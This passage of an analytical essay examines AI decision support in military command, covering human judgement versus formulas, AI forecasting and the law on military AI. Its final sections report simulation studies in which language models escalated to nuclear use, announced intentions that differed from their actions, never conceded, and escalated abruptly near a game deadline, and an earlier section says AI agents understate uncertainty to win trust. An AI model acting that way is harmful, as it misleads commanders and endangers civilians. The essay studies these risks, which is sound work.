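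Their argument about shared models is easier to quantify. Suppose ten headquarters each have a 10% chance of falling for the same feint. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten fall for it is one in ten billion. If all ten rely on one model that has a 10% chance of being fooled, the chance is 10%. Real staffs are never independent, because their officers attend the same schools and read the same doctrine, so the true difference is smaller. Still, a common model removes much of the disagreement that might expose the feint. It may also make the force easier to predict. In an article for the Modern War Institute, Antonio Salinas, a US Army officer, and the historian David Gioe warn that commanders who come to rely on the machine may drift towards predictable strategies, which are easier to defeat.

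The slowest of these harms is that officers lose practice at making decisions. Defence Connect's *From aye, aye to AI* describes how an officer who works out a decision from doctrine has to reconstruct the situation, which makes the judgement her own. With a language model, she can get a finished answer without that work. Johnson adds in his CSIS essay that live data tempt generals to run small engagements from far away. Their junior officers then get little experience of hard decisions, and may have to make them alone when the enemy jams the communications link.

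If relying on algorithms erodes officers' judgement over time, trials with today's officers will make human oversight look more effective than it will be later. An officer who doubts the label on a relief agency's building today may have spent six years reading raw reports. Her successor in 2040 may have approved ten thousand labels without ever building an assessment from scratch, and the same rule requiring human approval would then provide less protection. No armed force has used language models long enough to show whether this happens over a career. The same software could also give a lieutenant hundreds of simulated battles to practise on, so the effect depends heavily on how forces train.

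Salinas and Gioe also worry that relying on algorithms would discourage bold decisions. They list victories that, in their view, no algorithm would have recommended, such as the bayonet charge of the 20th Maine at Gettysburg in 1863, when barely 350 men had nearly run out of ammunition. Nobody has tested these decisions on an algorithm, so this is a guess. Their account of D-Day even counts against the worry, because better information made a bold decision possible there. Eisenhower could risk the crossing because Allied forecasters had Atlantic weather data and found a 36-hour break in the storm, while German forecasters lacked those data and expected the storm to last for days.

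### Overconfidence in a new weapon

The critics' best experimental evidence concerns cyber weapons. For *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer ran a wargame with 580 players in 115 teams. Each team of four to six acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state whose equally strong neighbour had seized a border region. In a second, more dangerous scenario, the neighbour invaded and was considering using nuclear weapons first.

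The researchers randomly assigned the teams to four conditions. In the first, teams had an "exploit", a way to break into the enemy's nuclear command system and cut off its ability to launch. In the second, they learned that the enemy had the same access to their own system. In the third, both were true, and in the fourth, neither was. The briefing gave the exploit "a high probability of success" but left unclear how long the effect or the access would last. It described the team's own vulnerability in nearly identical words.

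No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, 82% of the teams with only the exploit used it, as did 92% of those that were also vulnerable. Nuclear use followed the same divide:

| Team's condition | Used nuclear weapons in the second scenario |
|---|---|
| Exploit only | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 0% |
| Neither | 0% |

Forty-three teams wrote plans to attack the enemy's nuclear forces. Thirty-nine of those plans relied on the cyber attack, and nineteen of the thirty-nine combined it with other means, such as air strikes. But in the first scenario, 60% of players whose teams had only the vulnerability said it made them more restrained about nuclear weapons. Some teams reacted more dangerously by giving lower commanders the authority to launch, or by automating the launch.

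Players thus worried about uncertainty when the weakness was their own but largely ignored much the same uncertainty when the weakness was the enemy's. In a later essay, *Neither Pandora’s box nor a panacea*, Schneider writes that players facing a no-win situation "wished away the uncertainty". She adds that the effect was strongest among those with little knowledge of nuclear strategy, who were more willing to use the exploit and to attack the enemy's nuclear arsenal.

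That the players were overconfident is an inference, and Schneider and colleagues write of "perhaps-misplaced" certainty. Players had read that the attack would probably work, so a cabinet facing a nuclear strike might reasonably have tried it. The organisers also never ruled on whether the attack succeeded. A better sign of overconfidence is that just over 30% of the teams without an exploit wrote one into their plans, though nothing in their briefing suggested they had one.

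The claim about expertise is less secure. Schneider and colleagues report that the players who used the exploit included nuclear and cyber experts as well as lay citizens and students. In the second scenario, the 48 teams that included a nuclear expert used the cyber attack somewhat less often than teams overall, but six of these 48 teams used nuclear weapons, compared with three of the 49 teams without such an expert. Nine cases are too few to show that teams with an expert are more likely to use nuclear weapons, especially as this comparison doesn't separate teams with the exploit from those without it, but they give a reason to doubt that having an experienced person in the room is enough of a safeguard.

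Schneider argues that AI may make this problem worse. Unlike exploits, many AI agents are designed to win their users' confidence, and they understate how uncertain their recommendations are. A leader who already hopes for an easy victory may then get a fluent assessment that predicts one. Syed Ali Abbas, of the Pakistani think tank CISS, describes a similar danger for deterrence. Software can turn conflicting reports into a ranking or a probability, and leaders may feel that the uncertainty has shrunk when the software has only hidden it. They may be able to estimate the damage from a first strike quite precisely, but they can't predict the enemy's response nearly as confidently. If fear of that response was keeping them from striking, the software has removed that restraint.

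CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports some evidence on the other side, from randomised crisis games in early 2023. The players had at least ten years of national security experience, and varying how much AI a rival power used had no observable effect on their strategy. This eases concern about fear of an enemy's AI, but Schneider worries about confidence in one's own AI, which the games did not vary.

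### What supporters of the software can answer

People rather than computers chose the Vietnam metrics, and the officers who inflated the body count did so by hand. On this view, Vietnam is a warning about institutions that reward good news, and an honest institution could use better software without repeating the mistake. Critics can accept most of this and still worry, because people also choose what the software scores. Salinas and Gioe note that a force that values protecting its own troops above completing the mission will build different systems from one that rewards initiative. Once such a preference is part of a ranking, a newcomer may mistake it for a neutral calculation.

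Vietnam did not discredit counting in general. Gallitelli cites Christopher Lawrence, who used a database of 752 battles between 1904 and 1991 to argue that force ratios, rates of advance and casualty estimates help determine the outcome of battles. Clausewitz called superior numbers "the most common element in victory". Pool and colleagues wanted to keep the hamlet grades and improve them through clearer instructions and more language training for advisers. Without the grades, Washington would still have had to rely on the same advisers' impressions, which would have been harder to compare.

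Experienced commanders have misjudged wars badly without software. Salinas and Gioe cite the Gallipoli landings of 1915, Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union in 1941 and the failed Allied airborne assault in the Netherlands in 1944. In each, bold commanders relied on assumptions that went beyond a realistic assessment. They concede that admiration for boldness suffers from survivorship bias, since people remember the gambles that worked. This is a strong argument against trusting a general's instinct alone. It also weakens the appeal to *coup d'œil*, because historians usually credit a commander with it after a victory, when a gifted commander and a lucky one look much the same.

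Supporters can add that nobody can audit an intuition. A tester can run a classifier on a thousand old images and count its mistakes, but cannot rerun an officer's feeling that something is wrong with a building. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat partly meet this objection by proposing "narrative audits", which record a commander's reasoning so that others can hold him to it. If he writes the record before the outcome is known, they can also compare it with what happened. This would work well for an intelligence officer who judges hundreds of buildings a year, but much less well for a general or a minister, who may make only three or four strategic decisions in a career, too few to separate skill from luck. The same shortage limits any test of strategic software, because there are not a thousand comparable decisions about ending a war to test it on.

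## The case for dividing decisions between people and machines

People who want to divide decisions between humans and machines argue that the weight given to software and to experienced officers should depend on the task. They start from differences in how often a decision is made and how soon its result is known. A supply officer, unlike a minister, routes convoys every day and usually learns by evening whether they arrived.

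Avi Goldfarb of the University of Toronto and Jon Lindsay of Georgia Tech have made the most developed case for dividing decisions between people and machines. Their *Prediction and Judgment* (2022) argues that AI is not a simple substitute for human decisions because it supplies only predictions, which are one part of a decision. Their earlier *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020) defines prediction as filling in missing information. That information may concern the future, such as when a unit will run out of fuel, or the present, such as who is using a building. Judgement means deciding what the possible outcomes are worth.

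The decision about the suspected command post requires both predictions and a choice about how to weigh lives. Suppose *s* soldiers will die if the label is right and the strike is delayed, and *c* civilians will die if the label is wrong and the strike goes ahead. Striking at once leads to fewer expected deaths when the probability that the label is right exceeds *c*/(*s* + *c*). With two soldiers and thirty civilians, that threshold is 30/32, or just under 94%. The probability and both death tolls are predictions, and software might one day estimate them better than any officer. But the formula also counts every death equally, and measurement can't settle whether it should. If a government gives its own soldiers' lives double weight, the threshold falls to 30/34, or about 88%, so a 90% probability becomes high enough to favour striking. The law of armed conflict restricts how governments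 can weigh lives but doesn't specify the weights.

Goldfarb and Lindsay next draw on economics. When one thing becomes cheaper, the things people use with it become more valuable. Prediction needs data and judgement, so cheaper prediction makes both more valuable. A staff that used to find ten possible targets a day and now finds two hundred has twenty times as many decisions to make about what is worth attacking. This seems to conflict with the boast that Maven let twenty people do the work of two thousand, but both can be true if most of the two thousand were assembling data. In that case, the twenty who remain spend most of their day on judgement, and a force that chose them for their skill with the software may have chosen the wrong people.

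AI performs well when the data are good and the judgement is clear, meaning that people know what they want and can state it in advance. The National Interest's *Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War* contrasts combat with commerce, where common standards and stable institutions make both conditions easier to meet. An online shop wants sales and learns within hours whether its predictions were right, while an army learns slowly and faces an enemy who wants its predictions to be wrong. According to the article, junior personnel in an AI-enabled force will do more of the work of keeping the software in line with military aims.

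### Who should decide what

Routing supplies nearly meets both conditions. The army owns the trucks, knows roughly how much fuel each unit holds, and can say what it wants delivered and by when. It also finds out quickly when a route is bad. Brookings' *Artificial intelligence in war* suggests that machines may replace people on problems like this, which are well defined and have plenty of data. Software should therefore choose the routes, and an officer who overrules it should have a reason, such as a bridge that collapsed an hour ago. A person must still decide which units go short. If two battalions need shells and there is only one convoy, the choice depends on what the division is trying to achieve. Johnson warns in his CSIS essay that even routine logistics can lead to deaths in combat, so somebody needs the power to stop the convoy.

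Threat warnings to aircrew are a similar case. The Washington Institute reports that General Conley credits AI with cutting the time to get intelligence into the cockpit from twenty or thirty minutes to two or three seconds. Having a person review each warning would undo that gain, and a false warning will often cause no more than a detour.

Target nomination meets the conditions only in part. The software has plenty of images, but the enemy tries to spoil them, and an image doesn't show why men with radios are standing in a yard. The aims are clearer than in strategy because the law and the rules of engagement fix some of them beforehand. Software should do the searching, since no staff could look at everything, and an analyst should decide whether the evidence is good enough to nominate a building. The commander should decide whether to attack, because he knows what the operation is for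 and answers for the result. He could also make it a rule to delay a strike when either the analyst or the software's output casts doubt on the target. In Kahn and colleagues' account, the crew of the Vincennes overrode a correct identification, so such a rule might have saved the airliner.

A cabinet deciding whether to widen a war has neither good data nor settled aims. CSET distinguishes predictions based on physical laws from predictions about how people will interact, and finds that the second kind lacks accurate models and directly observed data. The cabinet can therefore rely heavily on software for some of the smaller questions within the decision, such as how long the stock of interceptors will last at the present rate of fire, but should treat its forecast of the enemy government's response as one staff paper among several. Elected leaders should make the decision, partly because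 voters cannot remove a model from office and no forecast can settle what risks a country ought to run. Those reasons would hold even if a model forecast the response better than any minister.

The level of war is an unreliable guide to who should decide. Ministers should decide on a strike against a single compound, for example, if the man inside is negotiating a ceasefire. A workable division therefore needs a way to take such cases out of the routine process, and targeting staff need to know enough about the talks to recognise when to use it.

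### Where prediction and judgement blur

Johnson doubts that machine analysis and human decisions will stay separate. He places them on a continuum, and expects biased thinking, politicised intelligence, bureaucratic inertia and the race to move first to erode any barrier between them.

Building a classifier shows how this can happen. Somebody has to label the training images. If the choices are "military" and "civilian", with no "unclear", a labeller looking at a warehouse with two armed guards must pick one, and her choice helps determine how the system treats guarded warehouses everywhere. Somebody else sets the score a building needs to be listed. The choice between 88% and 94% can imply a view about whose lives count for more, even if the engineer only wanted to keep the list short. The triage trap works the same way, because somebody has chosen which options the commander sees.

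A defender of the division can accept all this and reply that it shows where to look for hidden judgements. If a threshold contains one, the person responsible for the strikes should set the threshold. The defender can also demand an "unclear" label and insist that waiting always be an option. Johnson himself thinks people must decide when and how to change an algorithm's configuration, though he worries that junior leaders under pressure will make changes without authority.

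This reply works well for classifiers and optimisers, because an officer can read their thresholds and goals and order changes to them. It works less well for language models, whose draft plans reflect preferences acquired from a vast body of text and from their developers' training. An officer cannot inspect those preferences in any single setting. Unlike the statistical tools that Goldfarb and Lindsay mainly discussed, language models also produce reasons and comparisons of options in prose that reads like judgement. A headquarters can restrict the model to facts and forecasts, but a tired staff officer will be tempted to ask what it would do.

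### Which rules cover advice

The law of armed conflict binds commanders whatever software they use, so it indirectly covers the advice that software gives. The most detailed American rules on military AI cover weapons. Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban autonomous weapons. Before the rewrite, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the department's policy had never used the phrase "human in the loop", and that developers had to pass a senior review or qualify for an exemption. Experts told Breaking Defense that the rewrite added a flowchart and a working group but no major new limits.

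The directive's future is uncertain. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) claims that a January memo on AI "apparently" removed the human-judgement requirement. But on 5 June President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave Hegseth until about 3 September (90 days) to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews. This suggests the directive was still in force. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending in July, and it is unclear whether the department has issued it since.

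CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the new version should cover targeting software as well as munitions. Its definition would include any agent that can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator, even software that commands other weapons. This would close a gap, but because the definition excludes systems in which an operator intervenes, it would leave out a Maven screen on which a person approves every strike, which is where an officer's judgement and the software's output conflict.

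Trump's memorandum requires national security agencies to ensure that all the AI they adopt, including AI that gives advice, is reliable and controllable. But it doesn't divide decisions between people and software. The memorandum, which Nguyen and Horowitz assess in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, places accountability in the chain of command rather than with outside regulators. Its accountability clause concerns free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and Americans' privacy, and does not mention civilians in a war zone.

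Two bills in Congress would go further. Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) applies to any "artificial intelligence capability" as well as to autonomous weapons. But part of it lets people supervise or stop "the use of force by the system", which fits a drone better than a system that makes recommendations. A bill that Senator Chris Coons has published (U.S. Senate, 2026) comes closer to dividing decisions by task. It would have the Pentagon sort weapons and AI capabilities by the level of human judgement needed to limit the risk to its own personnel and to civilians.

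Senator Kelly added his provision to the annual defence bill in June (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*). Senate Democrats blocked their chamber's version of the bill in July to protest the Iran war (War on the Rocks, *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*). Negotiators have since been working on a final text (Defense Daily, *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On 'Right To Repair' Reform*).

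At the United Nations, governments are discussing whether autonomous weapons need new law. More than 70 states supported a binding standard of "meaningful human control", or similar wording, at the session of 2–6 March, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*. The talks work by consensus, so those states can't impose the standard on the rest. The Cove, an Australian Army website, compares the policies of America's allies. Britain's defence ministry requires "appropriate human oversight" and NATO calls for "appropriate levels of judgment and care", but neither phrase specifies how long an officer should spend on a doubtful building.

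Two international texts deal with decision support more directly. The first is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and dozens of states have endorsed as a statement of good practice. In the second, the ICRC says that software may assist the people who make legal judgements about an attack but must not replace them. The ICRC also wants new treaty rules for autonomous weapons.

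| Rule or proposal | Whom it binds | Does it cover advice? |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | The Pentagon | No |
| Trump's June memorandum | US national security agencies | Yes, in general terms |
| Kelly and Coons bills | The Pentagon, if enacted | Yes on their wording, though Kelly's centres on the use of force |
| Standard under discussion at the UN | Nobody yet | No, weapons only |
| Political Declaration | Nobody legally | Yes |
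| British policy | The Ministry of Defence | Yes |
| NATO principles | Members politically | Yes |
| ICRC position | Nobody | Yes |

Dan Summers, in the War on the Rocks essay on the triage trap, wants allied governments to agree which judgements stay human before AI systems are fully integrated. Such an agreement would bind only the governments that joined it, but it would deal with advice directly. Coalitions need one because, if one country's software nominates a target and another country's pilots strike it, each government may assume that the other has asked whether the strike is wise. Summers doesn't want the list of human judgements fixed for ever, and thinks some limits could move as AI improves.

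### What the safeguards cost

People need time to make the judgements reserved for them. Summers calculates that a thousand strikes in 24 hours leave about 86 seconds for each, which is true if one team reviews them in sequence. Twenty teams would have nearly half an hour per target. A commander can also limit the number of strikes to what the reviewers can check. If a proper check takes 20 minutes, ten teams working round the clock can clear 720 targets a day, and a headquarters that wants a thousand needs fourteen teams. Such a cap would mean missed opportunities, mostly against targets that move. The commander could exempt launchers caught in the open and keep the cap for buildings, which will usually still be there the next day.

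Independent verification requires more staff and misses some real targets. Suppose the software and an analyst each pass 90% of real targets and wrongly pass 10% of civilian sites, and their errors are unrelated. If a strike needs both to agree, only 1% of civilian sites get through, but so do only 81% of real targets. Sending disagreements to another reviewer would recover many of the lost targets, but would mean an extra review in 18% of cases. These figures depend on the analyst forming her view before she sees the software's label. If she sees the software's 90% label first, her errors may follow the software's, and her agreement is then much weaker evidence that the target is real.

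Summers also proposes an AI red team, a system that keeps challenging each recommendation on legal, ethical and strategic grounds. It would be faster than a second analyst and probably cheaper, but if it used the model that produced the recommendation, it could miss the same errors. He concedes that questioning a machine's reasoning can use up the time the machine saved.

Recording dissent is easy by comparison. The officer who remembers the relief agency writes one sentence, and the commander has to answer it before he approves the strike. This takes a minute or two and makes it harder to brush her aside. Over time, the record could also show whose doubts deserve attention. But unless staff follow up the targets they let go, they will mostly learn about the doubts the commander rejected, which were probably the weaker ones. This is because the force may learn what a building was after striking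 it, but perhaps nobody finds out if it is left standing. Officers may also start recording objections to everything to protect themselves.

CSET recommends keeping a different record, one that lists system flaws and users' mistakes. An officer in each unit would maintain it, much as the services already report mishaps. Mackiewicz (2026), in *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High-Tempo Military Operations*, would add independent boards to investigate every AI-related failure. These boards would take no time from the commander during an attack, but a force striking hundreds of targets a day would need many investigators or a rule for choosing cases.

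Scope limits also take no time during an attack, because the commander sets them beforehand. CSET wants the commander to specify when, where and in what context staff may use a tool. For instance, he could bar a classifier trained on desert images from nominating targets in a forest. The drawback comes at the start of a war somewhere new, when the force most wants a tool but has none tested for the terrain. Language models are harder to confine, because staff can use the same text box to request a summary of intelligence reports and to ask whether to widen the war.

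CSET also proposes that people involved in lethal operations pass examinations and that units recertify regularly. Trump's memorandum ordered an AI curriculum for national security staff within 120 days, by about 3 October. Training takes people away from their duties, and Hegseth's 30-day target for fielding new models would mean repeating it often. The training is worthwhile only if it makes people better at rejecting wrong advice, which experiments should test.

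The foreword to Pfaff's *Fighting with Data* (2026), a US Army War College monograph, treats all this as a matter of design and calls for systems that "preserve responsibility" and "expose uncertainty". Most of that design has to happen before the fighting, including deciding what to do by default when nobody has time to settle a doubt. A commander might decide, for example, to hold off on striking a building when the analyst and the software disagree, unless someone can show that the people inside are directing fire at his troops.

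## Whether models or experienced people judge strategic questions better

Dividing decisions by task works only if somebody knows whether models or people do each task better. Psychologists have compared experts with formulas for more than seventy years, though mostly in predictions about patients, students and prisoners. Studies of political forecasting are closer to strategy, and researchers have more recently tested language models in simulated crises.

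### Experts against formulas

The American psychologist Paul Meehl set off the debate in 1954 with *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. He called it clinical prediction when an expert reads the facts about a person and forms an opinion, and statistical prediction when a fixed formula or table converts the facts into a forecast. Meehl found about twenty studies that compared the two, on questions such as who would break parole. In all but one, the formula did at least as well as the experts.

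Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, pooled 136 studies that compared formulas with experts in predicting health and behaviour. Formulas were substantially more accurate in 33–47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and experts in only 6–16%. In about half, neither was clearly more accurate. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate. Their advantage did not depend on how experienced the experts were, which counts against relying on length of service alone. Experts also did relatively worse when the evidence included interviews, so a strong personal impression may mislead more than it helps.

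Formulas predict better than experienced people largely because they are consistent. An analyst might judge how soon an enemy brigade will attack from its radio traffic, fuel deliveries and bridging equipment. She has sensible views on how much each sign matters, but on Monday she gives radio traffic less weight because it misled her last week, and on Thursday she is tired and relies on the fuel deliveries. A formula gives each sign the same weight every day. Suppose forecasts made with her usual weights would have a correlation of 0.5 with what happens, and her actual forecasts have a correlation of 0.8 with those. If her departures from her usual weights are pure noise, her actual forecasts have a correlation of only 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 with what happens, so a formula that copied her usual weights would predict better than she does. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg found this effect in 1970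 with 29 clinicians, who were generally less accurate than formulas that imitated their diagnoses.

Someone still has to collect the facts that a formula combines. Kuncel and colleagues (2013) note that people are good at gathering information but less good at combining it. On that evidence, an officer should report observations, such as vans or men with radios, and a formula should determine how much each one counts.

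Meehl also described a case in which the expert should overrule the formula. A formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but then his doctor reports that he has just broken his leg. The officer who remembers the relief agency may likewise know a decisive fact that the software lacks. However, in a 1989 review, Meehl, Robyn Dawes and David Faust concluded that clinicians left to themselves make too many such exceptions. A commander can therefore ask whether an objection rests on a specific fact that would change anybody's mind, or on a feeling about the case.

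All this research concerns questions that come up often. A parole board has files on thousands of former prisoners and knows who reoffended, so a statistician can estimate how much weight to give each factor. No one has that many records of ceasefire offers. An enemy can also study the formula and use decoys to defeat it, whereas patients don't usually try to mislead a formula used to diagnose them.

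### Experts on politics

The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested experts on questions much closer to strategy. Over nearly two decades from the mid-1980s, he collected about 28,000 forecasts from 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics professionally. A typical question asked whether a country's defence spending would rise, fall or stay about the same. He reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) that the experts did only slightly better than random guessing and worse than simple statistical rules, some of which just extended recent trends. Specialists were hardly more accurate in their own field than outside it. Experts who drew on many ideas and doubted their own conclusions beat those who explained everything by one big theory, and thinking style mattered more than credentials.

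Tetlock's next project was more encouraging. From 2011 his team entered a forecasting tournament run by an American intelligence research agency, with thousands of volunteers. The team called the best 2% each year "superforecasters", and most of them stayed near the top in later years, so luck alone can't explain their scores. Many had no professional background in the subjects, but they had practice that few generals or ministers have had: they had answered a great many questions, put numbers on their answers and soon learned whether they were right.

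### When to trust intuition

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career studying how intuition fails, while Gary Klein studied how people such as fire commanders use it successfully. When they examined their disagreement in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they found less of it than they expected. They concluded that an expert's intuition deserves trust only when the environment is regular enough for cues to predict what follows and the expert has had a chance to learn those regularities through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. The expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether the intuition can be trusted. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, likewise require immediate, accurate feedback and a predictable task.

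An air-defence operator comes fairly close to having both regular cues and practice with prompt feedback. Her cues are speed, altitude, course and transponder signals, and a simulator can give her hundreds of tracks to judge and show her at once which were hostile. But a simulator can't reproduce the fear of a real attack, and real attacks are too rare to practise on. Software also works well with regular cues, so her training is no reason to prefer her reading to the system's. The trained crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an airliner in 1988 after reporting that it was descending towards them, although their system correctly showed it climbing.

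A targeting analyst gets much worse feedback. Video shows within minutes whether a building collapsed, but it may never show who was inside. She could label buildings for six years and find out whether she was right only a few dozen times, which would make her familiar with the district without making her labels accurate. She doesn't need to be good at labeling to remember that the relief agency came back every winter, and a colleague can check that fact with a phone call.

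A leader deciding whether to go to war meets neither condition. He may make that decision only once or twice, each time against a different enemy, and the full results appear years later, when they are hard to separate from the effects of other events. His intuition that the enemy will give in therefore deserves very little weight, however long he has been in politics.

Kahneman and Klein name warfare and poker as settings that are highly uncertain but regular enough for people to develop skill, because the best moves reliably improve the odds. That seems right for a battalion commander who has fought forty exercises against a live opponent, but it is hard to apply to a president.

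Software has as few comparable wars to learn from as the leader does, so the leader's weakness is not a reason to let software decide. But scholars keep datasets of past crises and military disputes, and a staff could use them to work out how often attackers in roughly similar positions got what they wanted. The cabinet could start from that figure, and a minister who expects an easy victory would have to explain why this case is different.

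### AI forecasters in 2026

Language models can forecast political questions without a formula fitted to past cases. Metaculus, a forecasting website, ran a tournament from January to April 2026 in which 173 bots answered 297 scored questions about events up to May. Professional human forecasters still did better, but the gap had nearly closed.

*The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, extended the trend to July and put the best AIs at about 31 points, against 36 for the top professionals. The author expected parity in about six months. The 31-point estimate allows for scaffolding, the software around a model that can, for instance, search for news or combine several attempts. The estimate may be too low, because that allowance was about nine months out of date and a few top superforecasters told the author they were no longer confident of beating the AIs.

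ForecastBench, a separate benchmark, gives a similar result. According to Lightning Rod's *AI reaches human superforecaster range*, the median superforecaster still ranks first, but several AI systems fall within the humans' confidence interval, so the benchmark can't reliably distinguish them from the humans. Lightning Rod sells forecasting AI and has a model in that group. The comparison is also indirect, because ForecastBench last surveyed its human panel in 2024, on different questions.

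Tests on questions that have already resolved deserve less trust, because information about the outcome can leak into the model. The results can also depend on adjustments made only to the model's forecasts. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a test on 177 old Metaculus questions in which researchers rescaled the model's probabilities but not the human crowd's. They compared Brier scores, which measure the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, so lower is better. The model scored 0.0934 with the rescaling and 0.0999 without it, while the crowd scored 0.0952, so the model beat the crowd only with the rescaling.

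According to *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, top human forecasters and AIs also compete each season in the Metaculus Cup, which has about fifty questions, such as who will win an election in Nepal. An AI that won a season's Cup would clearly belong among the best human forecasters, but the win would not prove it was better than them, because one or two surprises in fifty questions can change who finishes on top.

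These results weaken the critics' claim that software can't predict how people will behave. On short questions with a clear answer, the best AI systems come close to people selected because they forecast better than nearly everyone else. A general or diplomat whose own forecasts have never been scored should probably defer to such a system on these questions, unless he has specific information that it lacks. This applies only to systems with a tested record, and a force can't assume that the chatbot a staff officer uses would forecast as well.

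Strategy requires more than answering forecasting tournament questions. A tournament question comes already written, with a deadline and a rule for deciding the answer, but in a crisis the hard part may be noticing which question matters. Most tournament questions also resolve within months, while it can take years to learn whether a war has produced a tolerable peace.

The most important strategic forecasts also depend on one's own choice. A cabinet deciding whether to bomb a dam wants to know whether the enemy will negotiate if it does, and whether the enemy will negotiate if it doesn't. The decision depends on comparing the two forecasts, but nobody can check that comparison because the cabinet can take only one of the two courses. An AI could therefore have an excellent record on elections and oil prices and still have no record of predicting how such a choice would change an enemy's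 behaviour.

### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have tried to get closer to such decisions by having models play national leaders or advise them. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) had models run invented countries, and *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared how models and people played the same game. Two newer studies use more recent models. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) had three models fight nuclear crises against one another, and *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds et al., 2026) asked eight models multiple-choice questions.

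| Study | Models | Players and size | Measure of escalation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues | Five, including GPT-4 and Claude 2 | Models only: eight countries per game, ten games per model in each of three scenarios | Severity score for each action, with nuclear use highest | All five escalated at times, in rare cases to nuclear use |
| Lamparth and colleagues | OpenAI's GPT models | 214 national security experts, and models playing the same US–China crisis | Actions chosen from a list with no nuclear options | Broad agreement, but models were more aggressive on some choices |
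| Payne | Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash | Models only: 21 games, 329 turns | Ladder of 30 options from surrender to all-out nuclear war | Tactical nuclear use in 95% of games |
| Jensen and colleagues | Eight American and Chinese models | Models only: 76 escalation scenarios, each prompt asked five times | Share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use | 8% to 23% by model, with nuclear use itself under 2% |

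Rivera and colleagues found that escalation came suddenly and followed no reliable pattern. The most violent model was a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training. Lamparth and colleagues found that telling models the players they simulated were strict pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the decisions, which is a serious flaw in a tool for rehearsing against a particular enemy.

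Payne's games come nearest to a real crisis. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, forecast the other's move and announced an intention, then chose an action that could differ from the announcement. Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the game randomly escalated an already extreme choice to simulate an accident. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear threats and strikes. No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions, even when it was losing.

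GPT-5.2 played very differently in games with a deadline. Against other models, it lost all four of its open-ended games but won six of the eight that had a time limit. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. In one game, it showed restraint for eighteen turns, then launched a nuclear campaign just before time ran out. Payne acknowledges that only particular scenarios had deadlines, so he can't fully separate the effect of a deadline from that of the scenario's story. Still, the result should worry a military that tests a model without time pressure and then uses it under a deadline.

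Payne also observed that in one of the lost games, Gemini wrote that its opponent's false alarms might be masking a real strike, but then forecast only a threat before the opponent struck. A commander who read this reasoning before trusting the advice would have found the right danger in it and might have assumed that the forecast took it into account.

The rules of the game account for part of the violence. On each turn, the side that escalates further gains territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead wins outright. So a concession loses territory, and a nuclear strike can win the game, with losses of forces but not of cities. Some prompts also included a statement that the model's opportunity might not come again. A model that escalated may simply have been following the game's incentives. Payne can reply that all three models faced the same rules and behaved very differently,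 so the rules don't explain everything.

Jensen and colleagues asked models for a single recommendation instead of having them play a game. Two scholars of international relations wrote the scenarios, and each model chose between no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat and nuclear use. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose nuclear use. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose it most often, in 1.9% of its answers, but was also the most likely to choose no escalation, at 58%. A model that was restrained on one subject was not necessarily restrained on another. Claude was among the least forceful in a crisis, yet it declined to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models.

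These studies don't show whether models have become more or less warlike over time, because the design of the test made more difference than the age of the model. GPT-5.2 took part in both of the 2026 studies. It always used nuclear weapons in Payne's games with deadlines, but almost never chose them in the multiple-choice questions. To find out whether newer models behave differently, somebody would have to run the 2024 games again with current models and the same rules.

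Pressure seems to matter in both of the newer studies. Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that the state's survival was at stake and raising a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. GPT-5.2 then chose nuclear threats or nuclear use 4.2 percentage points more often, and DeepSeek 8.3 points more often. The rise was statistically significant for only three of the eight models.

### What the simulations can test

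A more aggressive answer can be the better one, because a threat sometimes deters an attack that restraint would invite. Finding that models are more aggressive than experts is therefore evidence of worse judgement only if the experts were right. Jensen and colleagues did not collect answers from experts, partly because experts disagree sharply. They also warn that some differences between the advice models give to different countries may be appropriate. Their models chose nuclear options 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States, but the two countries have different nuclear strategies.

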